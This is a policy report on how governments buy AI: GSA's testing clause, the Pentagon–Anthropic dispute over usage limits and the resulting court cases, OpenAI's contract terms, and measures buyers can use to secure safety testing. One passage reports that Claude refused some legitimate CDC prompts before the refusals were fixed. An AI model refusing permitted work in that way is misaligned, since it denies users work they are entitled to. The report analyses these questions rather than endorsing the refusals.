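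In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the changes and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not remove the requirement entirely because the president's order still applies. Vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", bias, truthfulness and safety.

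Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found it hard to criticise testing for bias, but objected to putting it in the same sentence as an undefined kind of ideological content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology and civil rights group, thought that the final text offered fewer chances for political abuse than the first draft, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

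Secret benchmarks are useful because a vendor cannot prepare for them, but they make it hard for a vendor to challenge a result. If an agency suspends a chatbot for giving wrong answers about disability payments, outsiders can check those answers, but they cannot easily tell whether a suspension over ideology was fair if it was based on a secret test. Companies that expect political misuse will resist secret tests in general, including safety tests for leaks and errors.

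The March draft's sourcing rules banned foreign AI systems and any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. A government has good reason to worry about hidden flaws in a rival country's software, but a ban on every foreign component would also exclude harmless ones, leaving agencies with fewer alternatives when a vendor refuses a safety term. PSC welcomed GSA's move in June towards judging foreign ownership by risk.

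In the final text, contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish the design, parameters, code and data. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data. GSA's distinction makes sense as a security measure, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made. However, so few developers publish their training code that the exception probably covers hardly any leading systems.

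More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July that defended open-weight models partly as a protection against lock-in. Some signatories profit from the spread of these models, but they are right about lock-in, because an agency can keep running the version it tested. Rules that discourage open-weight models may therefore protect the government against foreign control while making it more dependent on American vendors.

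### How much is a right to test worth?

The right to test is most useful for AI built into other products. An agency with API access can usually test a model with its own questions already, but an assistant built into office software may offer no practical way to ask a thousand questions and collect the answers. The March draft required vendors to provide the tools for this. According to Wiley, the final text requires a contractor to provide technical capability, guidance and documents where compliance depends on how the model is set up.

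The government still has to use the right, and VA did not test clinical prompts even on the chatbot it had built itself. The new clause does not address agencies' shortage of technical experts. It also covers only automated assessments, which are closer to developmental than to operational testing. They can show how often a model gives a wrong answer, but not whether a tired caseworker would notice it.

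Even a simple test requires some statistics. Suppose an update doubles a chatbot's error rate from 1% to 2%. An agency asks it 1,000 new questions and investigates if 16 or more answers are wrong. If errors are independent, the agency will catch the change about 85% of the time, and will investigate about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If it asks only 100 questions and investigates at four or more wrong answers, it will catch the change 14% of the time. Someone also has to write the questions and know the correct answers, which for disability payments means taking experienced staff away from claims.

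An agency that finds a problem can suspend the system. Suspension is a serious threat to a vendor that earns money from each use, as OpenAI does under its current agreement with GSA, but it hardly affects the revenue of a vendor that has sold a year's access for less than a dollar. The liability cap is also weak when prices are low, because it depends on the size of the order. If the clause applied to an order at Google's promotional price of 47 cents per agency, the cap would be about 12 cents. Suspension also hurts an agency whose staff rely on the system, so the agency may tolerate a known fault unless it has kept another way to do the work.

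The clause is too new to show how agencies will handle this. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts on November 6, a month before this report was written. OpenAI's September agreement suggests that at least one leading developer is willing to sell on GSA's terms. The evidence of buyer power will be stronger once an agency has tested a model, found a serious fault and made the vendor fix it.

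Alston & Bird describes the clause as intended for GSA's government-wide contracts. It does not automatically cover the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with AI developers, where officials must negotiate any right to test.

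## What happens when the vendor wants tighter limits than the buyer?

GSA gave up its demand for a licence to use AI for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had announced a similar demand in January 2026 and did not drop it. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic insisted on restrictions that its customer wanted to remove, whereas many city vendors had offered less protection than officials asked for.

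### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's January 9, 2026, AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days, by July 8. That language lets the government use a system for any purpose the law allows, whatever the vendor's own policy says. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

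Hegseth also ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this order covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If so, a vendor that promised any lawful use but kept a filter to block certain military requests might violate this order, even though it would satisfy the first instruction.

The memo names two "primary" criteria for choosing models. Vendors must be able to deliver their latest model within 30 days of its public release, and models must do well on new benchmarks for objectivity. The second criterion could reward accuracy, but it appears in a passage about political ideology. Neither criterion directly measures how often a model fails in military use, and the 30-day target leaves testers little time to find out.

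The Barrier Removal Board can waive testing and other "blockers" only where no statute requires them. It can therefore waive a test that only the department's own policy requires, but not the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons.

Hegseth's reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. He also told programme managers to insist on designs that let one company's component replace another's. This would reduce lock-in, which soon became a problem for the department.

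### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, uses it did not allow ordinary customers. But its policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without a human decision). The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

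These limits were only written terms. Once Anthropic delivered a model for military use, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, so it would learn of a forbidden use only if someone reported it. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 prototype agreement while the limits were in force.

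In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

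### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

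Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that needed to phase it out six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. GSA immediately removed Claude from its USAi platform, and agencies including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs ended or suspended access within days.

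Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and Congress required challenges under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

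The California court suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the part on free speech.

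| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary (2010 law) | Anyone manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive (2018 law) |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to a model after delivery | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
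| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because it had no chance to respond first | Yes, because the need for speed allowed a hearing afterwards |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the 2010 law, and both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. They disagree mainly over motive. The D.C. majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth acted only when it refused the contract term. The California court answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years, and that Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press" had raised the risk. Both may be partly right, since the refusal seems to have caused the break and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

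The majority's best argument about risk is that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Military users need new versions, and only Anthropic decides how to train them. But every company that sells frontier models decides how to train them, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

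Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling although Congress's own words suggest a different meaning. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

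Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling. For now, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, but civilian agencies could still buy it through GSA in late November.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon could not obey its own ban immediately. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where Claude was part of Palantir's Maven platform. Tillipman cites *Washington Post* reports that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign and that commanders had become very dependent on it. If Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to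 six months, and in early March the department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Some customers could switch models more easily. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Replacing the model in a classified military system takes longer, partly because cloud companies and the department run security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it. They would presumably test a rival's model the same way. Careful testing can therefore add to lock-in, because the buyer has to repeat it before switching.

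The military's dependence on Anthropic gave the company some bargaining power, but not enough to keep the contract on its own terms. That dependence may explain why Michael was still negotiating after the designation. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in the spring. The court thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

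### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had been "rushed". By March 2, after protests from users and AI company employees, he had announced amendments. OpenAI disclosed some of the terms, which Tillipman analysed.

| Point | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI disclosed |
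|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Every lawful use except two | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | A ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Limits tied to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
| Intelligence agencies | Some intelligence work allowed | No use by the department's intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
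| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic would keep the power to enforce them | The government, at least at first |
| Technical control | None once the military has the model | OpenAI runs the system in the cloud, with its own safeguards |

Limits tied to existing law add little if the government can change the law or decide what it means. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would protect it against later changes. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the secretary can rewrite, and in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days. If the contract freezes the older policy, the Pentagon cannot remove that limit without OpenAI's consent. Tillipman says the public cannot judge this without seeing the full contract.

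The word "intentionally" causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and the answer includes 200 Americans. The analyst did not intend to monitor them, so the department could say it had kept its promise. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered predictable by-products would resolve this, but the disclosed language does not include one.

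If OpenAI disagrees with the government's interpretation, it can usually seek a remedy only after the military has used the system, perhaps months or years later. It could end the contract, but that would withdraw the whole product, and the reports about Claude suggest that the government might not let the company do this during a war.

OpenAI's strongest protection may therefore be what it calls its safety stack. The company says it controls access to the system, runs classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests), and keeps security-cleared staff involved. A classifier can stop a request before any harm occurs, which a contract clause can't do. But if the safety stack blocks a lawful request, it conflicts with the any-lawful-use term, and Tillipman could not tell which would prevail. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested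 "even if our safety stack annoys them".

OpenAI described more technical control over its system than Anthropic had over the military version of Claude. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a vendor disabling its model during an operation. The contract language may do that, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ability to run and update its own safeguards. If the Pentagon had mainly worried about a vendor's ability to interfere, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's did. The important difference seems to be that OpenAI accepted the government's authority to decide which uses are allowed.

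### The contract documents

More of the paperwork became public in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments, but the government blacked out large parts.

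The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also call for the company and the military to exchange information. Biddle concludes that the Pentagon expected the developers to influence how it used their technology. This weakens the claim that vendors had no place in such decisions, since officials had asked for their advice. Sharing information could also improve safety, because a developer that learns how a model failed in an exercise can fix it. But the developer may use the same access to find new work for its product, which makes the arrangement look more supply-led.

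The documents include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from Google and the other two companies, so outsiders could not use the documents to compare the terms Google and OpenAI had accepted for classified work, or check whether Google had kept any limits of its own.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth's main argument was about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who appoints the civilians in charge of the military, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over their decisions. A vendor's approval could also come too late in an emergency, such as an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a limit.

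He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the D.C. record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

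Ordinary refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The episode supports the Pentagon's view that a safeguard designed for the public may not suit a government specialist, but it also suggests that a buyer can get such a safeguard changed without threatening the vendor.

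Anthropic argued that a company may decline to supply a product for work it considers unsafe. This argument is more persuasive for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, so the military should take its warning about autonomous weapons seriously. The surveillance limit rested partly on the risk of collecting too much, but also on Anthropic's opinion that the law was out of date, and a software company has no special authority on that question. Still, the Pentagon had agreed to both limits and could have bought from another vendor when it changed its mind.

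Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, rather than vendors and buyers through what she calls "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, a contract binds only the companies that signed it and doesn't follow a public debate. Altman, for example, announced changes to an important surveillance term on social media. Competition also makes voluntary limits fragile. Altman told his staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, that it would do whatever officials wanted.

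Her argument is strong, because one vendor's limit has little effect if the buyer can switch to another vendor. But Congress may take years to act, if it acts at all. Until then, giving up vendors' limits would mean relying on existing law, which the Pentagon usually interprets first. Presidential policy is not much more durable than vendors' limits, since Trump's June memorandum on military AI replaced an earlier president's, and a later president could replace his.

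### Control, safety and bargaining power

Anthropic's two terms were use limits, not safety requirements, so keeping or removing them would not have changed how often Claude made mistakes. But a use limit can still prevent harm from those mistakes. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. If human reviewers catch nine of the mistakes, one gets through instead of all ten.

The Pentagon could have answered Amodei's warning with its own safety requirement, such as a maximum error rate for systems that act without human approval. This would have left the decision with the government while still taking the vendor's knowledge into account. It would also have applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

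Trump's June policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), shows that the government does want some safety properties. It requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and gives officials 120 days to propose standard test methods. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that his earlier directives contained no restrictions like the new ban on unlawful surveillance.

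The memorandum also says no company should be able to disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule about changes is a demanding safety requirement that goes further than GSA's clause, because it calls for approval as well as notice. Taken literally, though, the rule against disabling a system could also apply to OpenAI's safety stack. Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

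These demands make the rival explanation more precise. The government wanted reliable systems that no vendor could interfere with, and it would not let a vendor restrict lawful uses. Hegseth's readiness to waive tests is more direct evidence that it wanted some safety terms weakened. He could have used his choice of several suppliers to insist on better testing, but in his meeting with Amodei he used it to demand fewer restrictions.

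The government also had more power over Anthropic than its spending suggested, because it could frighten the company's other customers. The ceiling on Anthropic's agreement was $200 million, but the company feared that the designation and the ban on dealing with contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling. The estimate comes from Anthropic, which had reason to stress the damage in court, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions.

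Anthropic did not accept the term despite the threat, and it was large enough to survive losing the contract. A smaller vendor might have given in. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. A company with that fear may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model is unfit for a particular task, especially if it then has to refuse the work. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it can safely say so as long as it also signs the contract.

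## What can a government buyer do to keep its say over safety?

The Pentagon had several AI suppliers and used that choice mainly to remove limits on use. An agency that wants a safer system instead must know which tests and terms to ask for and be able to reject the product or leave the vendor. Six measures can help: in-house experts, tests before the award, pooled demand, staged contracts, outside evaluation and minimum requirements in law. All of them take time or money, so officials are likely to skip them when they have to buy quickly.

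### Faster buying in three militaries

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom are speeding up their purchases of military AI. It uses public documents, interviews with selected officials and a closed workshop to find out how legal and safety checks fit into the faster processes.

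In Ukraine, a state programme called Brave1 lets military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI surveillance systems. Products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review before they are listed, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulating AI in defence, because it wants rapid innovation.

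Through its Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials said existing policies on testing and ethics still applied. In a June 2022 plan, the Pentagon had promised a toolkit with standard contract clauses on independent testing and performance monitoring. GAO reports that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

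In 2024, the British Ministry of Defence set time limits of five years for equipment programmes and three years for digital ones. It now prefers to deliver a basic version quickly and improve it in use. Experts are supposed to challenge a programme's assumptions at the start, which could catch a safety problem early. But the new procurement policy does not explain how the ministry's separate commitment to responsible AI applies to these faster purchases.

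Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it is hard to establish how any of the three governments keeps its commitments when it buys quickly. This does not prove that the checks have weakened, since militaries keep many documents secret, but outsiders have to rely on the governments' own accounts. The study leaves out office chatbots and other support software, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

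Goussac and Boulanin want governments to question whether they need a system, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They think working more closely with suppliers could help officials question the need, but warn that companies could use the same meetings to shape the requirement. Their advice is sensible, though they did not compare systems bought with and without these safeguards.

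### Experts on the buyer's side

An agency with no technical staff has to ask the vendor what the risks are. In-house experts can write the requirements, choose the tests and judge a vendor's claim that an error rate is a trade secret. They can also speed up a purchase. Officials buying software to detect intruders on computer networks told GAO that trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists had delayed their work.

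Project Maven's officials built teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and product managers, and their later contracts had clearer requirements. This is encouraging but weak evidence that such teams help, because GAO does not separate the effect of the experts from that of experience.

Hiring specialists costs fairly little compared with a bad purchase. If an agency spends $1.5 million a year on five specialists who work on 15 purchases in that time, they add $100,000 to the cost of each purchase. The missing evaluation in the earlier worked example was worth $10 million to the agency.

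Hiring the specialists may be harder than budgeting for them, because AI companies can offer much higher salaries. Agencies also lose experts easily, as the Pentagon lost its reliability engineers after 1994. And expertise does little good if leaders have already decided not to test, which seems to have been the main problem with the chatbots at Veterans Affairs.

A written procedure can make up for some missing experience. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI. It guides public bodies through defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the results. A small city could follow these steps instead of inventing its own, and keep using them after an expert resigned. But someone would still need to know whether, for example, 95% accuracy is good enough for the job. The standard is voluntary,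 and there is little public evidence so far of governments using it.

### Tests on questions the vendor has not seen

OMB's memo M-25-22 tells agencies to test with data the vendor hasn't seen, because a vendor that knows the questions can train its model on the answers. Testing before awarding a contract also lets careful vendors win business from careless ones.

GSA's USAi platform makes it much easier for US agencies to keep their say over safety. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi*, before agencies can try a model, GSA checks its safety, such as whether it produces hate speech, then how well it answers questions, and then how it holds up to red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Agency administrators can see GSA's results and compare models on cost, speed and sensitivity to bias.

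GSA sometimes makes a company wait to join USAi. xAI's chatbot Grok was missing when the platform opened in August 2025, and FedScoop reported in September that it was still under review. A platform that admitted every model immediately would offer less protection, though the delay does not show that Grok failed a safety test.

GSA also repeats its tests, partly to find out whether a new version of a model justifies a higher price. Repeated tests can detect model drift, which a single test before the award would miss.

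A purchasing officer can use these results to draw up a shortlist but should not rely on them alone. A model that avoids hate speech may still misstate the rules on disability payments. GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional tests. An agency can run these tests on USAi before it buys, by asking several companies' models its own questions through the chatbot or the API.

GSA's sales pitch could encourage agencies to skip that step. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer describes testing as part of the "boring work" that GSA takes over so that agencies can "rapidly turn the key". Sharing the work is efficient, but GSA now earns fees from the platform whose models it evaluates. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported in September that agencies, which could use the platform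 for free at first, now pay a fee plus the cost of their use. This gives GSA another reason to want agencies to be satisfied.

The platform is also not certain to last. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop soon after the launch that it might become less relevant once the market solved the problem of access. If the platform closed, an agency that had left all its testing to GSA could lose the evidence from those tests.

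An agency's own test does not have to be expensive. If an experienced caseworker needs 15 minutes to write a question and check the answer, 1,000 questions take 250 hours, which costs $20,000 at $80 an hour. The questions are no longer secret once the agency sends them to a vendor's computers, so the contract should forbid the vendor to train on them, and the agency should keep some in reserve.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying a stricter method. In July 2026 it launched a programme in which companies and researchers volunteer their models for tests inside a closed environment. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the models are tested on "blind data", which reduces the risk that they saw the test material in training. NIST (2026) says developers will be able to compare their models with others on the same data and measures. The first three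 tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These will not help an official choose a benefits chatbot, but NIST could later apply the method to such a task.

No set of questions covers everything. Goussac and Boulanin point out that tests give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system may fail, partly because engineers often cannot explain how it reached an answer. This is a good reason to keep testing after the award rather than skip testing altogether.

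### Buying together

Small agencies have more bargaining power with a vendor when they pool their demand. Suppose a safety evaluation costs a vendor $3 million and 20 agencies each pay the vendor $1 million a year. An agency acting alone can withhold only its own $1 million, so the vendor saves money by skipping the evaluation even if it is certain to be caught. If all 20 agencies act together, they can withhold $20 million, and skipping the evaluation loses the vendor money on average if the chance of being caught is above 15%.

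Agencies can also share the cost of testing. If a central office pays $3 million for an evaluation that 20 agencies use, each agency's share is $150,000. The evaluation must cover what the agencies have in common, such as whether a chatbot leaks personal records, because a question about disability rules is of no use to the weather service.

GSA's experience offers some evidence for pooling orders. GSA kept automated testing rights in its AI clause despite industry objections, and OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms, while many cities could not even get accuracy figures. But GSA also has more lawyers and political backing than a city, so the size of its order may not be the only reason for its success.

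In its January 2025 plan for digital government, Britain proposed a central team that would negotiate technology contracts for many public bodies at once and open up more business to smaller British companies. These aims can conflict, because a contract for the whole government suits a company that can serve millions of users, and once that company has won, its smaller rivals have less reason to stay in the market.

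Agencies can reduce this conflict by pooling the terms and the tests while letting several vendors compete for the work. USAi partly follows this approach. GSA's chief information officer, Dave Shive, described it to FedScoop as a "model garden" from which agencies can choose, because models have different strengths. An agency that already uses models from two vendors can turn to one if the other refuses a safety term.

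Governments could also share tests across borders. Goussac and Boulanin note that each state is working out on its own how to buy military AI, without common terms or shared lessons. They recommend that states discuss procurement in existing talks on military AI. Joint purchases would be harder, because countries have different laws and may not trust one another with data. But shared methods already exist, and NIST reports that an international network on AI measurement has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluation.

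A central buyer can also use its bargaining power for goals other than safety. If it prioritizes speed or freedom of use, every agency that depends on its contracts gets those priorities too. Agencies therefore need permission to add their own terms, even if most rarely use it.

### Small first contracts and a way out

In a staged contract, the agency makes a small purchase first, tests the system in use, and buys more only if it meets agreed conditions. The first stage serves the same purpose as the small first batches of a weapon. Exit rights let the agency leave at any stage and take its data in a form another vendor can use.

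Buying in stages keeps an agency's threat to leave a vendor believable. Suppose 50 caseworkers try a chatbot for three months, and moving them to a rival would cost $500,000. If the vendor refuses a safety test worth $10 million to the agency, the agency gains by moving to a rival that allows it. If the agency gives the chatbot to everyone and connects it to all its systems, moving costs $12 million, more than the test is worth, so the threat is no longer believable.

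Maven's officials gave small contracts to several vendors before making larger purchases, and Veterans Affairs dropped its suicide-prevention software before it entered regular use. Both examples show that staged buying lets an agency back out, but not how often a later stage would have gone wrong without it.

How a vendor charges also affects how easily an agency can leave. To save money, GSA chose to pay for USAi by use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expected most of them to use the platform only a little. Paying by use also has a safety benefit, because an agency that suspends a faulty model stops paying for it. An agency that has already paid for a year's licences may feel pressure to keep using them.

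Running stages properly takes time because staff have to measure the results and keep the old way of working available in case the new one fails. Palmer complains that agencies have run separate pilots that solve "the same problems over and over and over again" in different ways. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that market research requirements and slow contract approvals keep many agencies from moving quickly from a pilot to full use.

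A pilot can also become permanent by accident if staff grow attached to it, as happened with free trials of cloud software. Before the pilot starts, the agency should therefore write down the conditions for expanding it and name the official who will decide. Goussac and Boulanin similarly argue that when suppliers improve military systems in steps, nobody may be responsible for the result unless someone is clearly responsible for each step.

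### Evaluation by outsiders

Most agencies will never be able to test whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. An outside body can run these tests once for all agencies. It can also be independent of both the vendor and the office that wants the purchase, and the weapons test office showed that this independence is useful.

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test AI models. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, sometimes before developers release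 the models. The two institutes have worked together.

| Programme | What it evaluates | What a purchasing officer gets |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's USAi | The safety, answers and robustness of models on the platform | GSA's results, and a chance to try the models |
| CAISSI | Mainly security risks and abilities of commercial models | Some published results and methods, but no approval to buy |
| NIST's AITE | Image analysis on hidden data | A comparison of models on a few specialised tasks |
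| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of frontier models | Some published reports and free testing software, but no certificate |
| UK AI Model Arena | Performance, reliability, robustness and security | Scores against the Ministry of Defence's own benchmarks |

The Model Arena is the closest of these to a purchasing tool. The British Ministry of Defence launched it as a pilot with the company Advai in November 2025. The AI Security Institute and CAISSI mostly study risks to national security. For example, *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first benchmark from a research agreement between CAISSI and the company Scale AI. The benchmark measures whether a chatbot will help with chemistry that could be used for either science or an attack. This matters a great deal to the public, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the chatbot will give a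 claimant the right deadline.

CAISI has begun to help buyers more directly. In March 2026 it agreed to give GSA tools and advice for choosing benchmarks and testing models in real federal work. The two bodies also plan guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments, including from procurement specialists, on a draft publication about AI evaluation. Officials who can read evaluation reports critically are less likely to be swayed by a selectively chosen score.

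The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further and proposes a new body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that safety claims for AI "rely entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen, which is an exaggeration given the work of USAi and the government institutes. But the concern about assessors who depend on their clients is well founded, since the federal cloud programme had this problem when companies hired their own. Public funding would remove that conflict of interest, but taxpayers would have to pay for the evaluations.

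Another weakness of certifying AI is that a certificate covers only the version the assessor tested. If the vendor updates its model every two months and an assessment takes four, the certificate is always out of date. A buyer can deal with this only by requiring the vendor to give notice of changes and accepting a shorter repeat test for small ones. The agency also has to test the system on the agency's own work, since no general certificate covers that.

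### Minimum requirements in law

Unlike the previous five measures, which depend on officials who want them, a statute also binds officials who do not. Even the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a test that Congress has required. A statute is therefore the only one of the six measures that directly addresses the rival explanation, that safety terms are missing because the buyer has other priorities.

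Guidance alone may not be enough, because agencies can easily fail to carry it out. OMB told agencies to align their AI policies with its procurement memo by December 29, 2025. GAO warned that results depend on what each agency does. It noted that Veterans Affairs had not fully carried out earlier OMB guidance on buying and so missed the chance to save billions of dollars.

The best American precedent is the law on weapons testing, which has preserved an independent test office for more than 40 years but did not prevent cuts to its staff in 2025. A legal minimum for AI would need protected funding as well as a duty to test.

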